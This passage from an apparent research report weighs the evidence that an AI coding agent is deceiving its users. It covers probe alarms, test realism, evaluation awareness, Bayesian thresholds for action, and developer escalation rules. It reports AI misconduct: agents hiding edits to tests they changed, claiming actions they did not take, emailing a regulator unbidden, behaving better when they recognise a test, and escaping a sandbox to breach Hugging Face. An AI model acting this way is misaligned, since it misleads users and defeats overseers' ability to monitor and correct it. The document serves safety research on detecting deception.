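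OpenAI's measurements show how large this uncertainty is. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 classified its own earlier conversations as tests or real use. It correctly classified at least 98.9% of each kind of traditional test and mistook only 5.38% of real conversations for tests. But in two groups of alignment tests, its reasoning explicitly mentioned an evaluation in only 1.2% and 26.8% of runs. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats unprompted mentions as a lower limit on recognition, and success when asked as probably nearer to an upper limit. For these tests, the limits are too far apart to narrow down *s* much.

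If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, that is poor evidence that the model hasn't recognised one, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also warns. Internal evidence cited in *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) supports this. Work at Anthropic translated a model's activations into text and found signs of test recognition on about 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

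Recognising a test weakens a clean result only if it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic's steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested that it can. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite further evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research that suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, while adding reasoning about evaluation reduced it. They also give a hypothetical example in which a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a safety limit of 10%. If being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in deployment is 25%. An average over test-like and realistic situations could hide such a difference, so the company should report the agent's omission rate separately for each.

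METR (2026), an outside evaluator of frontier models, drew a similar conclusion about a real assessment. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, it warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed.

### Tests built from real use

The most direct way to make a model less likely to recognise a test is to build the test from real work. Williams and colleagues kept the beginning of real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next response. GPT-5.2 took at most about 14% of these simulated conversations for tests, which was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate on real ones.

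The method is less suited to rare deception. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. The simulation can also miss common failures if it doesn't match deployment closely. In one known fault, a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast rate of this fault for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2.

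Agents are harder to simulate because they depend on files, tools and network services. Williams and colleagues had a language model invent tool results for coding sessions by OpenAI employees, and asked a second model to distinguish real continuations from simulated ones. At first, the second model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the simulator received the original session, the matching code, examples of past tool results and read-only network access. The company investigating the coding agent already has the original run, so it can build its test situations by changing one message in that run.

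But the changed message can still show the agent that it is being tested. Souly and colleagues distinguish an unrealistic environment from a suspicious task. They built a close imitation of the coding tool Claude Code and ran ordinary tasks in it. When they asked three of the models to tell these runs from real use, the best was right only 62% of the time. The models still recognised the sabotage situations as more test-like than real work, although the environment was the same. A suspicious task undermines the test less if the agent would meet the same task in deployment and find it just as suspicious. A real user might threaten to reject changed tests, but would not supply a conveniently editable log.

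More recent models are harder to convince that a test is real. Ahlqvist and colleagues asked models to compare a simulated audit with a transcript of real use and say which seemed more realistic. A perfect imitation would win half the time. Ordinary audits won 10% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% with GPT-5.5. When a copy of the tested model criticised each step of the audit and chose the most realistic revision, the rates rose to 26%, 7% and 6%. In a separate set of coding audits, running the model inside a real coding tool raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8.

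Realism also changed which misbehaviour appeared. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It stopped doing so in the realistic audits, which gave it a person to contact. In the realistic audits, Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, because the tasks were longer. The coding agent is suspected of something similar, so a short, contrived honeypot might miss the conduct that set off the alarm. The company should use full-length tasks, even if that means running fewer of them.

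### Whether evidence has to be behavioural

An investigation may also have to convince people unfamiliar with probes. Greenblatt (2025) argues in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to persuade decision-makers to do anything expensive, such as withdrawing a model. One of his examples is a deception probe that raises more alarms when the model gets a fake opportunity to escape. He thinks the evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that people can understand, even if the internal method has strong theoretical and experimental support.

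Greenblatt still sees uses for internal evidence. It can lead investigators to bad behaviour they would not otherwise have found, or support one interpretation of behaviour they have already seen. Developers can use it to compare ways of removing a flaw, and people who find it convincing can take less demanding precautions. It could also trigger a commitment a company had made in advance.

His claim is a prediction about audiences, and he offers little evidence for it beyond the example. One commenter wanted him to test it against past responses to risk, such as the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals. Willison (2026) provides some support from practice, quoting a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point of its blackmail experiment was to have vivid results to describe to policymakers. Another commenter compared probes with recordings of the brain's electrical activity, which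 doctors act on even when a patient has no outward symptoms. Doctors trust those recordings because earlier cases established what the patterns mean, so internal evidence might become persuasive after a similar record of success.

Persuasive behaviour can also mislead. The behaviour in the shutdown experiments was easy to understand, but the obvious interpretation, a drive to survive, was probably wrong. The company might likewise alarm its managers with one vivid honeypot result while leaving out the 29 refusals. Evidence can convince an audience without having a high likelihood ratio, and Greenblatt's argument is about what convinces an audience.

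The reply to Greenblatt is that internal evidence matters most when behaviour is uninformative. If a deceptive agent recognises every test and behaves well, good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and only evidence from inside the model can change the estimated probability of deception. In *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) formally analyses when compliance in a finite set of tests can identify a model's underlying alignment if the model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

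This reply is sound in principle, but it depends on having a probe that works on such agents. Showing that a probe works on them requires known examples of deception that behaviour does not reveal, which are the hardest to label. The closest available test uses model organisms that deny their hidden beliefs, and Cooney and colleagues found that the Apollo probe's alarms were almost worthless on them. A probe that performs this badly would be little help even in cases where behaviour provides no evidence.

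The two positions are compatible if the company uses the alarm to decide where to look. As another commenter told Greenblatt, a credible alarm from a probe gives investigators a reason to search for behaviour that confirms it or shows that it was false. The company could use the coding agent's probe to pick out runs with high scores, then compare each run's report with the record of what the agent did. Greenblatt cautions that enough searching can make almost any model look bad, so the company should decide in advance how many situations it will try and report the results of all of them.

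A manager doesn't need to understand activations to follow a result such as "the agent hid the edit in 80 of 100 reports when disclosing it would have meant losing the job, and in 25 of 100 when a script would have revealed the edit". If the company finds no such pattern, it can't tell from behaviour alone whether the agent is honest or recognised the tests.

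## Combining the results and choosing an action

The company can now combine its results on the coding agent into one probability. Bayes' rule still works by multiplying likelihood ratios, but each ratio has to allow for the results already seen. Call the results E₁, E₂ and E₃ in the order they arrived, and write D for a deceptive case and H for an honest one. Then

odds after = odds before × P(E₁ | D) / P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | D, E₁) / P(E₂ | H, E₁) × P(E₃ | D, E₁, E₂) / P(E₃ | H, E₁, E₂)

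where the bar means "given". The last ratio compares deceptive and honest cases that have already produced the first two results, and such honest cases are rare. If the probe flags 1% of honest cases and a second detector flags 30.7% of those, the company needs about 19,000 honest cases to find 59 that set off both. The later ratios will therefore often be guesses, so the company should check how far the answer moves when it changes them.

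### The example from start to finish

Every input here is an assumption. One response in 10,000 is deceptive, and the probe flags 73.2% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones. The second detector catches 80% of the deceptive cases that the probe flagged, and the two detectors' false alarms have a correlation of 0.3. The agent also takes the bait in a single honeypot, which deceptive agents do 10% of the time and honest agents do 0.1% of the time. After the first row, each row of the table changes one assumption.

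| Assumption changed | After the first alarm | After the second alarm | After the honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 1.9% | 66% |
| Error correlation of 0 | 0.7% | 37% | 98% |
| Error correlation of 0.5 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 54% |
| Base rate of 1 in 1,000 | 6.8% | 16% | 95% |
| Base rate of 1 in 100,000 | 0.07% | 0.2% | 16% |
| Probe flags 11.41% of honest reports like this one | 0.06% | 0.2% | 14% |
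| Honest agents take the bait 1% of the time | 0.7% | 1.9% | 16% |
| The agent took the bait once in 30 attempts | 0.7% | 1.9% | 8.5% |

It is plausible that 1% of the honest agents that reach the honeypot would take the bait. If role-play causes most of the detectors' joint false alarms, most of these agents will be playing a character, and they may take bait more readily than the average honest agent. A rate measured on ordinary honest agents would miss this. With the 1% rate and a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the final probability is only 1.9%.

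The calculation also assumes that the company builds the honeypot from the flagged run, with the agent's memory and files restored. If it instead tested a fresh copy of the same model in an unrelated task, the result would be evidence about the model but not about the report, because the copy would be equally likely to take the bait whether or not the report was deceptive. The company should keep one probability for the report, to decide whether to hold it, and a separate one for the model, which matters most in deciding whether to withdraw it.

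### How probable deception must be before acting

Let *p* be the probability of deception, *F* the cost of acting against an honest agent and *M* the cost of failing to act against a deceptive one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and not acting has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed case costs 1,000 in some unit, the thresholds for four possible actions are:

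| Action | Assumed cost if the agent is honest | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Hold this report for a person to review | 1 | 0.1% |
| Stop the agent from editing tests | 10 | 1.0% |
| Pause the agent | 100 | 9.1% |
| Withdraw the model | 500 | 33% |

The 0.7% probability of deception after the first alarm is enough to justify holding the report. Holding it takes little effort and is reversible, so waiting for corroboration first would be a mistake. But this depends on the base rate and the false positive rate. In the two rows of the earlier table where the first alarm leaves the probability below 0.1%, the effort of reviewing every flagged report outweighs the benefit.

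Two alarms justify removing the agent's permission to edit tests. A company that treated the detectors as independent would calculate a probability of 37% from the same two alarms and withdraw the model. After the honeypot, the probability is 66%, which justifies withdrawal. However, withdrawal is not justified in four of the seven variations, while pausing the agent is justified in all but one.

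The costs need the same scrutiny as the probabilities. The formula assumes that, when the agent is deceptive, acting prevents all the harm and costs nothing. If withdrawing a deceptive model also costs 500, withdrawal saves only 500 of the 1,000, and the threshold rises to 50%. But hidden edits in thousands of jobs may cost far more than one misleading report. If *M* is 10,000, the threshold for withdrawal under the original formula falls to 4.8%.

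Some steps don't depend on the probability of deception. The record shows that the agent changed the failing test, so the company should restore the test and tell the user, whatever the agent intended.

### Which test to run next

A test is worth running if at least one possible result would change the action. At a probability of 1.9%, the company needs a further likelihood ratio of about 26 to justify withdrawing the model. At the rates assumed earlier, an intervention on activations has a ratio of at most 3, which could raise the probability only to 5.4%.

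A single honeypot result could push the odds of deception past the threshold, but it usually won't. If the agent is deceptive, the honeypot multiplies those odds by 1.44 on average (the geometric mean over its possible results), compared with 1.47 for the intervention. If the agent is honest, the averages are 0.91 for the honeypot and 0.72 for the intervention, so the intervention is better at clearing an honest agent. The better test therefore depends on whether the company is considering a drastic action or wants to end a precaution.

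Ending a precaution can take more evidence than starting it. If the second detector had raised no alarm, the probability would have fallen from 0.7% to 0.2%. That is above the threshold for holding the report, so a person would still have to read it.

For the coding agent, a reasonable order is as follows. The times are rough guesses.

| Test | Time | What it shares with the first alarm | Why it comes at this point |
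|---|---|---|---|
| Read the record and the system prompt | Minutes | The text of the run | Can reveal role-play, which changes the value of every later test |
| Run a second detector | Seconds, if calibrated in advance | The same run and perhaps the same innocent cause | Cheap, but seldom decisive |
| Resample with suspected triggers removed | Hours | The same model and task | Shows whether the alarm and the omission have the same cause |
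| Change the incentives, then try honeypots | Days | The same model, but new behaviour | Can produce evidence strong enough for a drastic action |
| Intervene on the activations | Days | The flagged direction | Helps rule out topic and formatting as causes |

The last three tests depend on the snapshot saved during the original run.

The first two tests only re-examine the original run. Gao points out that activations are a fixed function of what the model has read, so a perfect reader of that input would learn nothing more from the activations. Probes can still help because actual readers are far from perfect. But new behaviour under changed conditions supplies information that wasn't in the original run.

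### Fixing the rules in advance

Before running the tests, the company should write down what each explanation predicts, how many samples it will take, and what action each result would lead to. Gao proposes a similar contract for monitors that specifies the property to detect, the information available, the cases to keep separate between training and testing, when the score is read, the unit that counts as one alarm, the comparison method, the calibration data and the costs. Changing any of these afterwards changes the claim being tested.

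Without such a plan, an honest agent can easily look deceptive. Suppose the company runs ten independent tests, each positive for 60% of deceptive agents and 5% of honest ones. About 40% of honest agents will test positive at least once. If the company reports only a single positive result, that result appears to have a likelihood ratio of 12, but getting at least one positive in ten tests has a ratio of only about 2.5.

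An investigator has similar freedom in choosing which question to ask. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training GPT-4.1 to report its hidden objectives, then asking it eight questions. The researchers scored each question by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. The trained model scored 0.98 on one question about a hidden objective and 0.32 on one about harm. An investigator who chose the question after seeing the answers could make the same agent look candid or evasive.

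Selective follow-up can also lead the company to dismiss a real case. If five independent tests each catch 60% of deception and the company closes the investigation at the first negative result, it will close 92% of deceptive cases. The company can also dismiss a real case by searching the run for something that could have triggered the alarm innocently. Nearly every long run contains an odd instruction or a suspicious word, so finding one is weak evidence of honesty unless such features are much more common in honest runs that trigger the alarm than in deceptive ones that do.

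The company can stop testing as soon as the probability crosses a threshold, provided it has included every result so far, even the null ones. For an honest case, the chance that the running product of correctly calculated likelihood ratios will *ever* reach *K* is at most 1/*K* (Ville's inequality). So at most about 1 in 26 honest cases that have set off both detectors would gain the further factor of 26 needed for withdrawal, however many tests the company ran. This limit doesn't hold if the company treats dependent results as independent. The company should also plan to stop without an answer if the budget runs out or no remaining test could change the action.

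### When the results conflict

Suppose removing the flagged component makes the agent disclose the edit, but the agent declines the bait in 30 honeypots. With the rates assumed earlier, the causal effect has a likelihood ratio of 3. If deceptive agents never recognise the tests, the 30 refusals have a ratio of 0.04, and the two results together cut the odds of deception by a factor of about 8. If half of deceptive agents recognise every test and behave well, the refusals have a ratio of 0.54, and the two results together raise the odds by a factor of 1.6. The odds stay the same if about 29% of deceptive agents recognise the tests, but nobody knows the actual percentage for a real agent.

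These results may not conflict. A trained reflex could produce both if it depends on the flagged direction but not on bait. The company should give each explanation its own probability, because a single "honest" category would obscure this possibility. If the agent's omissions also stay the same when the user threatens to reject changed tests, a reflex becomes the leading explanation. Retraining would then make more sense than treating the agent as an adversary.

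Suppose the agent takes the bait at the first attempt but removing the component has no effect. The likelihood ratios are 100 and 0.5, so together they still raise the odds fiftyfold, and the company should act on the behaviour. The lack of a causal effect is mostly evidence about the probe, which may have detected a by-product of the decision or raised a false alarm that happened to lead investigators to real misconduct. Either way, removing the component would not reliably fix the model.

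A result can also be very unlikely under every explanation on the list. The likelihood ratios might then look unremarkable while all the explanations are wrong, so the company should check its software and data and look for another explanation before calculating further.

### How developers escalate alarms

Developers have published little detail on how they escalate alarms from activation probes. OpenAI has published a specific rule for a different kind of internal alarm, raised by monitors that read an agent's chain of thought. The rule followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

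OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a rule under which the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This fits the threshold calculation for a reversible step that does little harm. If a pause does 10 units of harm and a missed case does 1,000, staff should pause unless they can bring the probability of a true positive below 1%, which is seldom possible in half an hour. The rule is practical only if severe alerts are rare, and it doesn't specify a probability threshold.

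The incident also shows that evaluations can continue despite warning signs when nobody combines the evidence. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents in late May using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders handling a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or its significance, and the evaluations resumed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June had also failed to stop the evaluation.

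OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour. The company is also defining severity levels and deciding who can pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart.

Some of these practices predate the incident. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records OpenAI's statement that it had escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes an OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents that reviews interactions within 30 minutes of completion, assigns a severity level and sends suspicious cases to people. Such a system would handle the first steps well for the coding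 agent in the example, but the company would still need its own estimates of how much evidence each alert provides.

OpenAI published another framework in September 2026, this one for disclosing misaligned behaviour. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, and sets no fixed timetable for complex cases. These deadlines govern public disclosure, so an investigator cannot use them to decide how much evidence justifies an action.

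Developers' broader safety policies mostly address what to do as models become dangerously capable, not how to respond to a single probe alarm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes commitments to add protections as models approach dangerous capability thresholds, and to halt development or deployment if those protections are insufficient. A probe alarm on one report is evidence about how the model behaved, and a model can behave deceptively without crossing any capability threshold.

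### Whether anyone has validated a whole procedure

Researchers test investigative methods in auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden aim and another team or an automated agent tries to find it. None of the auditing studies discussed here tests a procedure that starts with a probe alarm, gathers further evidence and ends with a decision.

*AuditBench* (2026) compares tools on 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. Black-box tools performed best overall when the researchers built them into a structured workflow, though white-box tools helped on some models. The automated investigators often failed to use relevant evidence that the tools had found. Raw white-box output was too long and noisy for them, so the researchers had to add several stages of filtering. A procedure can therefore fail even if each of its tests works, because whoever reads the results may misinterpret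 them.

Black-box methods did worse in two other games, both cited in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. In Anthropic's auditing game, a team with only black-box access failed to find the hidden misbehaviour. In a study that FAR.AI's researchers worked on, the investigating team could not identify the deliberately underperforming models with black-box methods alone. The games used different models and investigators, so they do not settle which kind of evidence a company should trust more.

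The way researchers implant the hidden aim affects the result too. In *AuditBench*, models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from example conversations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that success on aims implanted by narrow fine-tuning may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

Cooney and colleagues point out that building better tests is circular. To label a model's statement as a lie, researchers must show that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. The tests can therefore include only lies that some method can already detect. The team also did not train any models to evade the detectors, which a dangerous model might have learned to do.

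Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that a detector can be one useful tool among many, even if it responds to general misbehaviour and not specifically to lying. The strong hope, which they consider well out of reach, is that a detector can support claims such as 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. The company needs only the weak hope to justify holding a report or restricting a permission, but it would need the strong one to clear an agent because its activations look honest.

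Gao also found reason for caution when testing monitors alone, since none of the four settings met the standard for a valid alarm policy. Gao treats the benefit of acting on an alarm as a separate question that needs its own evidence.

To validate the procedure, researchers would have to fix its rules in advance, apply it to models with known hidden aims and to honest models that had also set off the probe, and count the wrongful actions and missed cases. *AuditBench* can't be used to count wrongful actions, because every model in it has something to find. Showing with 95% confidence that the procedure leads to wrongful withdrawal in at most 5% of honest cases would require testing it on 59 independent honest cases without an error. Treutlein and colleagues' audit included only two benign models.
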